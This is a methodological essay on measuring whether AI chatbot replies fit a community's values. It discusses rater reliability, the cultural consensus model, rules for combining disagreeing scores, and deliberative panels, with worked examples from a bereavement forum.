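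The 2025 *AI Christian Benchmark* from The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Protestant organisation, relied entirely on authorities for its ratings. Seven Christian scholars graded answers from seven AI platforms to seven questions that people often type into Google. The questions were about who Jesus is, whether he really lived, whether he rose from the dead, whether God exists, why God permits suffering, what the gospel means and whether the Bible is reliable.

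The researchers used the free versions of the platforms and gave no context about the user. The scholars edited a rubric for each question and graded the answers by hand. A score of 65 or more meant an answer broadly reflected the Nicene Creed, and 80 or more meant it reflected the organisation's own statement of faith and historic Protestant confessions.

In Graham's summary of the *AI Christian Benchmark*, DeepSeek R1 and Perplexity each scored 64 overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash 61, GPT-4o 59, Grok 4 52, Claude 4 Sonnet 50 and Llama 3.7 40. No platform reached 65, although The Gospel Coalition describes the top two platforms' answers as broadly consistent with the creed.

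The scores depend both on whether an answer describes Christian teaching correctly and on whether it presents that teaching as the answer. Several platforms lost marks for giving Muslim, Jewish and secular views similar space, though an answer can do that and still describe the Christian view accurately. The Gospel Coalition itself writes that every platform could score 100 if the user asked for an answer consistent with the Nicene Creed. The low scores therefore mostly reflect how the platforms answer by default, and are weak evidence of how well they can describe Christian teaching.

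*Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026) tested 46 models on questions such as whether adultery is wrong if one's spouse fully agrees to it. The average ethics score was 2.3 out of 5, and it rose to 3.9 when the question included words such as "in Christianity".

The upper threshold of 80 also narrows the community the benchmark represents, because it stands for Protestant confessions. An answer about salvation that follows Catholic teaching could satisfy the creed and still score below 80. None of the seven scholars' biographies mentions a Catholic or Orthodox affiliation. The benchmark is therefore a reasonable test of faithfulness to evangelical Protestantism, but its name implies a broader scope.

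The Gospel Coalition reports no measure of agreement between the scholars who graded the answers, and doesn't say whether more than one scholar graded each answer. It did check that grading more answers would have made no significant difference, but that check doesn't account for variation in the scholars' marks.

The missing figure matters most for the thresholds. Suppose each scholar graded one question for all seven platforms, and the scholars' severity varied with a standard deviation of 8 points. The average over seven questions would then have a standard error of about 8 ÷ √7, or 3 points. Seven different scholars could easily have given the top platforms 61 or 67, so it would be unclear whether those platforms fall short of 65.

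The ranking is safer, because a severe scholar would lower every platform's mark on that question. The 24-point gap between DeepSeek and Llama would probably remain if different scholars did the grading, but the 3-point gap between DeepSeek and Gemini might not, since scholars can also differ over which kinds of answer they prefer. An easy remedy is to have two scholars grade the same fifth of the answers without seeing each other's marks. The Gospel Coalition planned to have AI platforms do the grading in a larger edition. That makes this check even more useful, because nobody can tell whether a model grades as well as a scholar without knowing how closely two scholars agree.

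### When all the choices are alike

Even well-chosen raters can only show preferences among the texts they are given. Zhang and colleagues give an example similar to the bereavement forum, in which someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, both groups will choose one of those, and it will look from the ratings as if they want the same thing.

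To see how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. For most requests, three of the replies represented the two ends and the middle of one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression. The fourth reply was an ordinary one from Llama, Meta's family of models.

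The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models, and GPT-4o judged the values in their replies. In English, every model's replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41 percent of people's scores fell within the models' range.

That comparison probably exaggerates how much people differ. A typical person's score on each dimension was based on about seven choices, if the requests were evenly divided. Even people who chose at random among the three prepared replies would get different averages, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores were based on all the requests, so they varied much less by chance.

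The sets of replies are stronger evidence that a model's replies express similar values. Only 15 percent of sets of four replies from one model included a reply with traditional values, and 30 percent included one emphasising security. Making the model's word choice more random didn't reliably widen the range of values, because replies can differ in wording while expressing the same values.

The remedy is to have one model write all four replies together and to instruct it to represent diverse values. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. With this method, traditional values appeared in 60 percent of sets and security in 53 percent.

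Choices between such replies also made better training data. Models trained on them to favour a particular value beat their original versions about 70 to 90 percent of the time, compared with roughly half the time when the training replies came from ordinary sampling. GPT-4o both made the choices and scored the results, so the gain shows that a preference is easier to learn from choices between varied replies, but not that people would like the trained models.

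The Community Alignment dataset uses this method with human raters. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each conversation, raters first chose among three deliberately varied replies and one ordinary Llama reply, then wrote the following messages themselves. They explained their choice in 44 percent of comparisons. At least ten people rated the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same text.

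With this method, a model still determines how the replies differ. Asked for four different replies to the widow, it might produce religious, practical, philosophical and cheerful consolation, all in long paragraphs, and no question about how Tom took his tea. On a forum with its own customs, some of the choices should be replies that members wrote.

### Raters without settled views

People will usually give a rating when asked, whether or not they had an opinion beforehand. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of people's ratings on scales up to 100. They searched for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. About 20 percent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

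One person in PRISM rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The ratings of the greeting may mean nothing, because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about. The answer about Kanye West can seem fair or evasive, so its rating may depend on which thought comes first.

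The researchers classified 44 cases in which identical text received scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. The sample contained only inconsistent ratings, so these numbers don't show how common either problem is. The researchers attributed all the inconsistencies on generic content to a lack of preference, but most of those on questions of value to preferences formed on the spot. Such preferences are therefore the greater worry for a study of community values.

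Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that the wording and type of content affected them. This suggests that inattention isn't the only cause. Averaging many ratings may not cancel the errors either, because inconsistent raters can lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters rated content about 13 points out of 100 less harmful than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

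This doesn't establish that the remaining ratings were better. Someone who rates almost everything as very harmful will look consistent, because their scores have little room to vary. Filtering for consistency could therefore favour harsh raters over thoughtful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves models trained on such ratings.

Members of a real community may have firmer views than paid raters from outside it, at least about situations they know well. Someone who has spent years on a bereavement forum has probably thought about unwanted advice, but may never have considered whether a machine should claim to have lost a brother. Researchers can check how firm members' views are by having them rate a few texts again a week later, rewording a few others, and letting them answer "I don't know".

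Asking raters the same question again won't reveal that they understand it differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each of them could still give the same ratings every time. To detect these differences, researchers have to ask raters to explain what they were judging.

### What raters expect

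People also judge a text partly by what they have heard about its author. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six models on three tasks: producing an image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. Each person first saw a page describing the model. A third of the descriptions were accurate, a third overstated how good the model was, and a third understated it.

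Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description gave its intelligence an average rating of 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after they used the model but didn't close. The quality of what people produced depended on the model they actually used, and the description had no significant effect on it.

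Changes in people's opinions were related to whether the model had met their expectations, but not significantly to the quality of their work. However, the measure of quality may have been too noisy to show a real relationship. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with human raters' scores at only 0.30, about as weakly as the human raters' scores correlated with each other.

The participants rated a whole model after using it, and a member who reads one reply may react differently. Still, partisan readers also respond to what they hear about a model. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that warning Republicans that models might lean left, and Democrats that they might lean right, made the models less persuasive.

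The simplest protection is to hide who wrote the text, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did. In a later round of their study, people judged Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, the most left-leaning of the major models. Musk is a well-known critic of "woke" AI, so raters who knew which answers were Grok's might have read them differently. The Gospel Coalition's description of its method doesn't mention hiding the platforms' names from the scholars.

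Hiding the author can also remove information that members have good reason to care about, as with the invented brother in Reply B. One group of members could rate the reply without knowing who wrote it, and another could rate it after learning that a model did. The first group's ratings would show what members think of the words, and the second group's would show whether they accept those words from a model.

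### People who stand in for members

Many studies recruit residents of a country, or crowd workers with a suitable profile, instead of members of the community, and treat their ratings as the community's. Nationality is a fair definition when the community is the nation, but it hides smaller groups. If a religious minority makes up 5 percent of a country, a representative sample of 3,000 people will include about 150 of its members, and the average will mostly reflect the other 2,850.

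Zhang and colleagues matched their survey samples to each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Within every country, people differed widely in the values they preferred, even allowing for some chance variation. A rater's nationality therefore gives only a rough idea of what they will approve of.

Crowd-work sites let researchers choose people by what they say about themselves, but even a low rate of false claims can put many outsiders in a small community's sample. Suppose 50 people in a pool of 1,000 belong to a community, and all of them say so. If 2 percent of the other 950 also claim to belong, perhaps to qualify for paid work, that adds 19 people, and more than a quarter of the supposed members are outsiders.

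Experienced crowd workers may also read text differently than members do. Morabito and colleagues recruited people in the United States who had completed more than 100 earlier studies and had approval rates of at least 98 percent. These workers are likely to follow instructions carefully but, as the researchers acknowledge, may differ from casual users. Someone who evaluates chatbots every week may see Reply A as a complete and competent answer.

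Checking membership can compromise raters' privacy. On a forum about opioid recovery, linking a rater to an account could expose someone's drug use, so it would be safer for moderators to send the invitations and keep the names private. Researchers who can reach only a few confirmed members can have them rate some of the same texts as the crowd workers. If the two groups' scores are close, the crowd can reasonably rate the rest. If they aren't, adding more crowd workers will make the crowd's scores more precise but won't correct the difference.

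## What does disagreement among members mean?

Even confirmed members of a community will give different scores. Suppose ten members of the bereavement forum rate Reply B, the one with the invented brother. Five give it 90 and five give it 20. The average is 55 whatever caused the split, but how researchers should respond depends on the cause. Some raters may have been careless, or the raters may have understood the text or the question differently. The forum may contain groups with different values, or its members may disagree about one value without forming groups.

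### The patterns that different causes leave

| Cause | Pattern in the ratings | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Careless rating | One person's scores match nobody else's, or their own when a text comes up again | Repeat some texts |
| Ambiguous text or question | Scores scatter on particular texts, and raters' reasons show different readings | Reword the text or question and ask again |
| Subgroups with different values | The same people take the same sides on many texts | Compare agreement within and between groups on new texts |
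| A value the whole community disputes | Scores split on texts involving that value, the split lasts, and both sides include people from every group | Ask for reasons and look for the split inside each group |

A single score from each person can't separate these causes, but written reasons help. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026) shows this with ratings by native Arabic speakers from Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria. Three people rated each of 9,738 answers from six language models for cultural appropriateness, on a scale from 1 to 5, and had to explain every score. Two raters' scores were within one point of each other 74 percent of the time, and the intraclass correlation was 0.58.

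On the most contested answers, some raters gave a 1 and others a 5, and both sides gave coherent reasons, which is good evidence that they weren't careless. But this doesn't show whether they disagreed as individuals or as members of different regional groups, because the three people who rated an answer usually came from different regions. To find out, researchers would have to check whether raters from the same region kept taking the same side.

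The raters' reasons also show that the question is ambiguous. Gemini 3.1 and Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic speakers, had average ratings of 3.84 and 3.83. When raters gave Gemini a 1 or 2, 28 percent of their reasons cited a secular or Western framing, and 6 percent cited an error of fact or scripture. For Fanar, the figures were 6 and 29 percent. Raters therefore used "culturally appropriate" to judge both an answer's values and its accuracy. Two raters with the same values could disagree about an answer that takes the expected position but misquotes a verse, because only one of them checked the quotation. Asking about values and accuracy separately would remove that disagreement.

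Altinisik and colleagues chose topics on which Arab and Western expectations differ sharply and did not look for topics that divide Arabs among themselves. Their figures may therefore understate how much Arabic speakers disagree about values in general.

### The cultural consensus model

Anthropologists have long had to learn about a culture from people who give conflicting answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed a way to estimate together both the culture's answer to each question and how well each informant knows those answers. They reasoned that people who know a culture will agree with one another, while people who are guessing will agree only by chance.

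Their model makes three assumptions:

- **Common truth:** each question has one correct answer, which is the same for every informant.
- **Independence:** informants answer separately, so their answers resemble each other only because they know the same correct answers.
- **Equal difficulty:** an informant is equally likely to know the answer to every question.

That likelihood is the informant's competence, D, which runs from 0 to 1. Someone who doesn't know an answer guesses among the L options. Two informants can therefore match because both know the answer, because one knows it and the other guesses correctly, or because both make the same guess. Adding up these possibilities gives

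chance of a match = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) ÷ L.

Two people with competences of 0.8 and 0.5 answer true-false questions. Both know the answer to 40 percent of the questions (0.8 × 0.5). On the other 60 percent, at least one is guessing, so their answers match half the time, which adds 30 percent. The model predicts that 70 percent of their answers will match.

Researchers start with the matches and work backwards. Correcting the observed share of matches for guessing gives the product of the two competences:

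D₁D₂ = (L × share of matches − 1) ÷ (L − 1).

Here the product of the two competences is (2 × 0.7 − 1) ÷ 1, or 0.4. One pair isn't enough to find each person's competence, since 0.8 × 0.5 and 0.4 × 1 both equal 0.4. Adding a third informant makes this possible. If this person matches the first on 74 percent of questions and the second on 65 percent, the products for those pairs are 0.48 and 0.30. The first person's competence is then the square root of 0.4 × 0.48 ÷ 0.30, or 0.8, which makes the second person's 0.5 and the third's 0.6. With more than three informants, there are more equations than unknowns, so researchers look for the competences that best fit the equations.

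The model then gives more weight to competent informants. If the person with competence 0.8 says "true" and the person with competence 0.5 says "false", the probability that the answer is "true" is 75 percent, assuming both answers were equally likely beforehand.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-false questions of general knowledge. Competence estimated without the answer key correlated at 0.93 with competence estimated from the key. The method also recovered every correct answer but one. It missed that one because most students wrongly believed that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton, and a method that relies on agreement can't detect a mistake that most people share.

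When the model's assumptions hold, nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle about 95 percent of true-false questions with 99 percent confidence.

### Testing for a single shared culture

To check whether a group shares one culture, researchers put every pair's corrected agreement into a table and use factor analysis to find the main patterns in it. Each pattern's eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement it accounts for. If everyone draws on the same set of answers, the first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and every informant should have a positive score on the first pattern. For the students, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about 5. Many later researchers require a ratio of at least 3.

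The positive scores matter as much as the ratio, because two camps that gave opposite answers to every question would also produce one dominant pattern. In that case, one camp would have positive scores on the pattern and the other negative.

Romney and colleagues found consensus on one topic but not on another in a Guatemalan town. When 24 people said which of 27 diseases were contagious, the first pattern accounted for 69 percent of the variation and the second for 8 percent. When 23 people said which diseases needed hot or cold medicines, the figures were 23 and 20 percent, and 11 people had negative scores. The researchers then analysed only the 12 people with positive scores, in case they formed a separate culture, but found no shared pattern among them either. They concluded that the informants had no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

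Some groups within a community may share a view about values while others do not. Schuster, Brewis and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank*, analysed answers from 392 Palestinians to 60 statements about women's empowerment and gender-based violence. They found no view shared across the whole sample. Women shared a view, as did some smaller groups, such as women who reported discrimination, but men did not share one in any subgroup the researchers examined. An overall average would have hidden the women's shared view, and comparing "the women's view" with "the men's view" would have implied that the men agreed with one another. The men may have disagreed, or some may have given guarded answers because interviewers recruited people in public places and asked about a sensitive subject.

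A group can also come close to passing the test while containing subgroups. *What makes partnerships work?* found an overall consensus with a ratio of 2.96. The researchers then subtracted the agreement that one shared culture would predict from the agreement they observed. The remainder correlated at 0.75 with the original pattern, which suggested that some participants shared further beliefs that others didn't.

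A high ratio also doesn't show that the agreement came from real members. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes a test in which two language models each played four people from each of 20 countries and answered 310 moral scenarios per country. The median ratio was above 22 for both models, and every country passed. But the same model wrote all four people's answers, so the assumption that the answers were independent was false.

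### Where the model fails for values

The consensus model suits value questions like "Would most members approve of this reply?", which has a correct answer that some members know better than others. It suits "Do you approve of this reply?" less well, because no answer is correct for the whole community and treating dissenters as less competent is therefore a mistake. Romney and colleagues warned that data on preferences would need other models.

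The weighting can make this mistake worse. Suppose eight forum members with an estimated competence of 0.9 approve of a reply, and two with an estimated competence of 0.2 disapprove. Approval is 80 percent if everyone counts equally. Weighting by competence raises this to 7.2 ÷ 7.6, or 95 percent. The two dissenters may understand the forum well, but the model gives their votes very little weight because they disagree with the others.

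Independence is also doubtful in a real community. If a popular moderator has often praised replies like this one, members may agree because they defer to the moderator. The model would count their agreement as evidence of shared knowledge.

Later versions relax some of the assumptions. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) describes one for scores on a continuous scale. It allows questions to differ in difficulty and people to use the scale differently, so a member who scores everything 15 points low doesn't look like a dissenter. It also allows several sets of correct answers. The paper adds a neural network that predicts a group's consensus on items nobody has rated by comparing them with similar ones. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) introduces a version that estimates the number of cultures from the data and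 handles missing answers better, which is useful because members rarely have time to rate every text.

Allowing several cultures is an improvement, but the version of the model for continuous scores assigns each person to only one. A forum member may side with religious members about prayer and with secular members about humour, so assigning that person to one culture would misdescribe some of their views.

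Using language models in place of members can distort how much disagreement appears. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, prompted ten models to answer the World Values Survey for ten countries. On religious values, the models' consensus matched people's on 80 to 100 percent of questions, but the main pattern in the answers explained about 17 percentage points more of the variation among models than among people. On happiness and well-being in the less ethnically diverse countries, that pattern explained about 31 points less among models than among people.

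Pothugunta and Lalor also remove the minus signs when they calculate competence. Someone who consistently opposes the majority could therefore count as highly competent, which the original test was meant to prevent.

### Differences between countries and clusters of raters

Disagreement between groups means little unless researchers know how much people disagree within each group. In CuBEs, Ayad and colleagues' scenes of possible AI faults, the majorities in the 12 countries agreed on only one of 11 questions, but the five raters within each country often disagreed too. Agreement within countries, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.28 overall and ranged from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria.

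Countries with identical opinions could easily produce a similar result. Suppose 60 percent of people in every country would say that a scene shows a fault, and the rest would say it doesn't. A majority of five randomly chosen people would still say "no fault" 32 percent of the time, so all 12 majorities would agree only about 1 percent of the time. Even with 15 independent answers per country, roughly what three scenes per question would provide, the majorities would all agree only about 6 percent of the time.

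Some of the differences may still be real. Raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter than the others about scenes involving stereotypes. But a language model had adapted every scene to each country, so raters in different countries read different versions. Their labels could differ because their values differ or because one country's version contained a more obvious stereotype. Having people from two countries rate both versions would help separate these explanations.

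Researchers can choose groups in advance, such as countries, or look for them in the ratings. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) looked for groups among seven students who had decided whether 620 posts and comments from a debating forum contained a story. The students' agreement was 0.40 on Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for more than two raters. The researchers then divided the students into two clusters based on how well pairs agreed, and agreement rose to 0.50 in one cluster and 0.61 in the other.

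Agreement inevitably rises somewhat when researchers cluster people who agree and then measure their agreement on the same texts. With 620 texts, however, chance would typically shift a pair's kappa by only about 0.04, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole increase. A fairer test would form the clusters from half the texts and measure agreement on the other half.

Nabhani and colleagues split the texts in half and ranked the students on each half by how readily they called a text a story. The ranking was the same for both halves. This is strong evidence that the disagreement wasn't just careless labelling, but the students may still have shared one idea of a story and differed only over how much of it a text needed. Values could work the same way, so that two groups of forum members both dislike unwanted advice, but one tolerates a single suggestion and the other tolerates none.

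### Predicting which texts will divide people

If researchers know which texts are likely to divide members, they can collect more ratings of them. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried to predict disagreement about which values support an argument. For example, one argument for a multi-party political system was that it would bring in fresh ideas. One person might link this to universalism, because more people get a voice, and another to achievement, because more problems get solved.

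The researchers used labels from four people for eight values, and counted an argument as subjective for a value unless all four agreed. They trained models to imitate each person and checked whether the imitations disagreed, then compared this with training a model to predict disagreement directly. They measured both approaches by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Imitating individuals scored at most 0.36, below the 0.51 for random guessing, while direct prediction reached 0.80.

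Direct prediction is the more promising approach, though the comparison wasn't quite even. The researchers balanced the data for direct prediction by adding paraphrased arguments, which they couldn't do for the imitations. Their definition also counts a single careless label as disagreement. Researchers can use a model trained this way to find arguments that raters are likely to disagree about, but people still have to find out why. The labels concern which value an argument expresses, so they don't show whether people would approve of it.

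In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators decide whether an issue is disputed before they judge an answer to it. The paper's benchmark, X-Value, contains 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages. Annotators first label each issue as global or regional, and as a matter of consensus or pluralism. On consensus issues, an answer must hold to the accepted values without excusing misconduct or steering the reader through selective information. On pluralism issues, it must respect local laws and feelings, include the main perspectives and avoid pushing one side. Annotators also check answers on both kinds of issue for false facts, insults and other problems. Failing any of these requirements or checks makes an answer inappropriate.

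This approach recognises that a firm answer can be right on one issue and unfair on another. But the verdict can then depend on how annotators first label the issue. A one-sided answer about religious law might pass if they call the issue settled and fail if they call it open. Altinisik and colleagues' Arabic-speaking raters marked answers down for presenting matters the raters considered settled as open debates, so applying the rules for pluralism to those matters would reward what the raters disliked.

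The regional label helps only if annotators define the region to match the right community. Chen and colleagues' evidence that countries disagree comes from a language model that played people of ten nationalities and judged 500 answers. For any two countries, the verdicts matched less than 90 percent of the time. For a particular congregation or forum, members' own ratings are a better guide to whether an issue is settled.

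### Combining scores when members disagree

After researchers exclude careless ratings and fix ambiguous questions, they must decide how to handle any remaining disagreement. Suppose four secular and two religious members of the bereavement forum score four new replies to the widow from 0 to 10, with 6 or more counting as approval. Bold marks the winner under each rule.

| Reply | Secular members | Religious members | Mean | Members approving | Lower group mean | Approval, secular / religious |
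|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular comfort only | 10, 9, 9, 9 | 2, 1 | **6.7** | 4 of 6 | 1.5 | 100% / 0% |
| Secular comfort with a brief mention of prayer | 7, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 1 | 5.3 | **5 of 6** | 3.5 | 100% / 50% |
| A bland line of sympathy | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5.0 | 0 of 6 | **5.0** | 0% / 0% |
| Equal parts secular and religious comfort | 8, 7, 2, 2 | 7, 2 | 4.7 | 3 of 6 | 4.5 | **50% / 50%** |

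All four replies win under one rule and lose under the other three, although nobody's ratings have changed.

The mean reflects how strongly members feel, which is useful when a few people would be badly hurt by a reply that others mildly like. But it treats one person's 9 as equal to another's. It also lets a large group's enthusiasm outweigh a small group's rejection, as happens with the purely secular reply.

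Majority approval is easier to explain, and nobody gains influence by giving extreme scores. It suits a forum that must either publish a reply or reject it. However, it counts weak approval as much as strong approval, and the same minority can lose every vote.

Reporting the full distribution shows that the last reply divides both groups, while the bland one leaves everyone indifferent. But it doesn't provide a rule for choosing a reply, and estimating a detailed distribution takes many raters. If ten members rate a reply and half approve, the standard error of that 50 percent is about 16 percentage points.

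One method scores each reply by the average rating from its least satisfied group, then chooses the reply with the highest score. This protects minorities, but it can also select a reply that nobody likes, such as a bland line of sympathy. The result depends on how researchers draw the groups, and dividing members into ever smaller groups eventually lets a single person veto a reply. Averages for small groups are also noisy, so the lowest of many such averages will often be low by chance.

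In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI proposes the last rule, "maximum equal approval", for answers on controversial topics. As many people as possible on each side should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who agree should be the same on every side. Researchers can measure this with a survey without deciding which side is right. Stray compares the idea to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

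Requiring equal percentages can leave some people worse off without helping anyone else. In the table, every secular member and half of the religious members approve of the reply that briefly mentions prayer. Under the equal-approval rule, it loses to a reply that only half of each group approves of. Scoring each reply by its approval in the group that likes it least would avoid this, because the two replies would tie at 50 percent and the secular members' approval could break the tie in favor of the one that mentions prayer.

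Stray's question also differs from the one in the table, because people can say an answer represents them fairly and still dislike it or think it gives their opponents too much room. Equal approval is therefore a better rule for a community that wants its groups to share a space than for one that wants its settled teaching stated plainly. Stray presents it as a democratic default for cases where people lack more specific knowledge, and accepts that it won't always give an ideal result.

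A single rating can matter as much as the choice of rule. One religious member gave a 1 to the reply that briefly mentions prayer. If that member had missed the mention and raised the score to 6 after rereading, the reply would win under every rule except the mean.

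## What does discussion add to individual ratings?

A member who misses a brief mention of prayer will probably not notice the mistake when rating alone, but in a deliberative panel someone else can point to the line. Discussion can also bring out facts and reasons that only some members had considered. But people may agree just because they don't want to argue with a popular moderator, so higher agreement after discussion doesn't prove that the ratings improved.

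### The steps of a deliberative evaluation

On the bereavement forum, a deliberative evaluation could have five steps:

1. Each member rates every text privately and writes down a reason.
2. The panel discusses a few texts that everyone rated alike.
3. The panel discusses the texts with the widest spread of ratings.
4. Members rate the texts again in private, or the panel agrees on a joint verdict.
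5. An organiser records the reasons on every side, including those of members who still disagree.

Without private ratings from before the discussion, nobody could tell what it changed. Rating privately again afterward also lets members disagree with the panel without social consequences. A joint verdict suits a forum that has to either publish or reject a reply, but it doesn't show whether members changed their minds or just gave in.

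Some researchers save time by discussing only the disputed items. For *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), three people rated how demanding test questions were, then discussed those on which their ratings differed by two or more points until they agreed. They found that they had misread some terms, lacked the knowledge to rate some questions, and couldn't explain a few of their ratings. This shortcut misses cases where people give the same score for different reasons. Two forum members might both give Reply A a 20, one because it offers advice and the other because it never mentions prayer. They would find this out only if they discussed Reply A even though their scores matched.

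The format of the discussion matters too.

| Format | Typical size and length | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus group | 4 to 12 people for an hour or two | Finding reasons and unwritten norms | One confident speaker can sway a small group |
| Citizens' jury | 12 to 25 people for several days | Reaching a judgement after hearing evidence | High cost for few participants |
| Large online dialogue | Hundreds of people for an hour or more | Finding statements with wide support | Little direct exchange between participants |

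### Panels that have judged what models produce

Very few studies have had panels of community members score free-form text for the values it reflects. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal et al., 2024) came close, as did a study that used focus groups in five African communities. Most other work on discussion concerns pictures, policies or texts judged without reference to a particular community.

For STELA, 44 people in the United States joined one of eight online focus groups for women, Latino, African American or Southeast Asian participants. Each person privately rated six to nine chatbot conversations on a seven-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and could explain each rating. A moderator then led four to six people through the same conversations in a 90-minute session. After discussing each conversation, participants rated it again without seeing one another's scores.

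In one conversation, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years of work disqualified them from a scholarship for the underprivileged. One participant objected that this answer could discourage someone from pursuing higher education, and another wanted the chatbot to admit that it couldn't tell. The researchers turned comments like these into 38 rules, such as not assuming anything about users that they haven't stated.

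Bergman and colleagues compared these rules with those developers had written for three models of the time. About 21 percent of the labels they gave to STELA's rules concerned impartiality, compared with 4 percent for DeepMind's Sparrow and none for Claude or Llama 2. Preventing harm accounted for 11 percent of STELA's labels and between 30 and 73 percent of the developers'. Part of this gap probably arose because the researchers left out clearly toxic conversations, which gave participants less reason to ask for rules against serious harm.

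The rules also don't show what the discussion added. Participants had already written down reasons before they met, and those reasons alone might have led to many of the same rules. Any future study with this design could easily test this by comparing the written reasons with the rules.

Workshops on South Asia better show how discussion changes a judgement, although they used pictures rather than text. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. They chose groups over interviews because participants' responses to one another can reveal cultural knowledge, and they provided digital whiteboards for anonymous comments. The sample leaned towards academics and English speakers, so it may mostly reflect upper-class city dwellers.

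Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, went further with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. Participants suggested prompts from their own lives, commented alone on the resulting pictures, and then met for about four hours. "Thick" refers to judging what a picture means to people in a culture as well as what it shows. The researchers grouped the participants' criticisms under five headings:

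- **Incorrectness:** a landmark has the wrong shape.
- **Missingness:** pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, never show a beach.
- **Specificity:** a sari comes from the wrong region.
- **Coherence:** people go boating at a Sikh place of worship, where nobody does.
- **Connotation:** every Pakistani man has a beard, which repeats a Western stereotype.

Some of the discussion filled gaps in knowledge. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant described ten days of celebrations for the festival of Nauroz, with egg-breaking contests, while another had never heard of it being celebrated in Lahore or Karachi. Other disagreements were about what pictures should show. One participant wanted some women in Western clothes so that Pakistan wouldn't look backward, and another wanted the pictures to show how most women dress. More facts wouldn't settle that dispute. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues conclude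 that dialogue can change or reaffirm people's judgements, but they base this on what participants said and don't measure how often either happened.

In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) tested large online dialogues, which peacebuilders already used, as a way to write policies for chatbots. For each of three topics, the process took two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 participants. Citizens' assemblies, which are larger versions of citizens' juries, can take months to arrange and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

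Participants read about the topic, wrote answers to open questions and voted on other people's answers. Nobody can read hundreds of answers, so software estimated how each person would have voted on the rest. GPT-4 drafted a policy from the answers that had support across demographic groups. Experts and then another public sample helped revise it. In a final vote, between 75 and 81 percent of a larger sample supported the policies. That is strong support, but people might have liked a policy written by experts alone just as much.

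Starting from general principles can also produce standards too vague to score a text. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, helped communities including Sri Lankan journalists and Nigerian influencers write rules for chatbots, and kept only the rules with high support in every opinion group. According to CIP's *Community Models*, people often proposed abstract values before concrete needs. A rule like "Be respectful" wouldn't help the bereavement forum choose between Reply A and Reply B. A community of former prisoners did produce a specific rule, that chatbots should recommend a lawyer before a parole officer. Discussing particular texts, as STELA did, makes specific rules easier to find.

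A panel can't read thousands of texts, but its conclusions can guide a judge that can. In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), members of the public set goals for chatbots' answers to mental health questions. Experts then wrote rules they predicted would achieve those goals, and an automatic scorer applied the rules. The score depends on the experts' predictions as well as the public's goals, so the public should also check some of the scored answers.

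### Do ratings get better or only more alike?

Discussion is most likely to help when people understand a text but disagree about how to judge it. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested this by asking people for a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single number. A wide range meant the rater found the item ambiguous. Ranges that overlapped less than expected by chance meant the raters disagreed.

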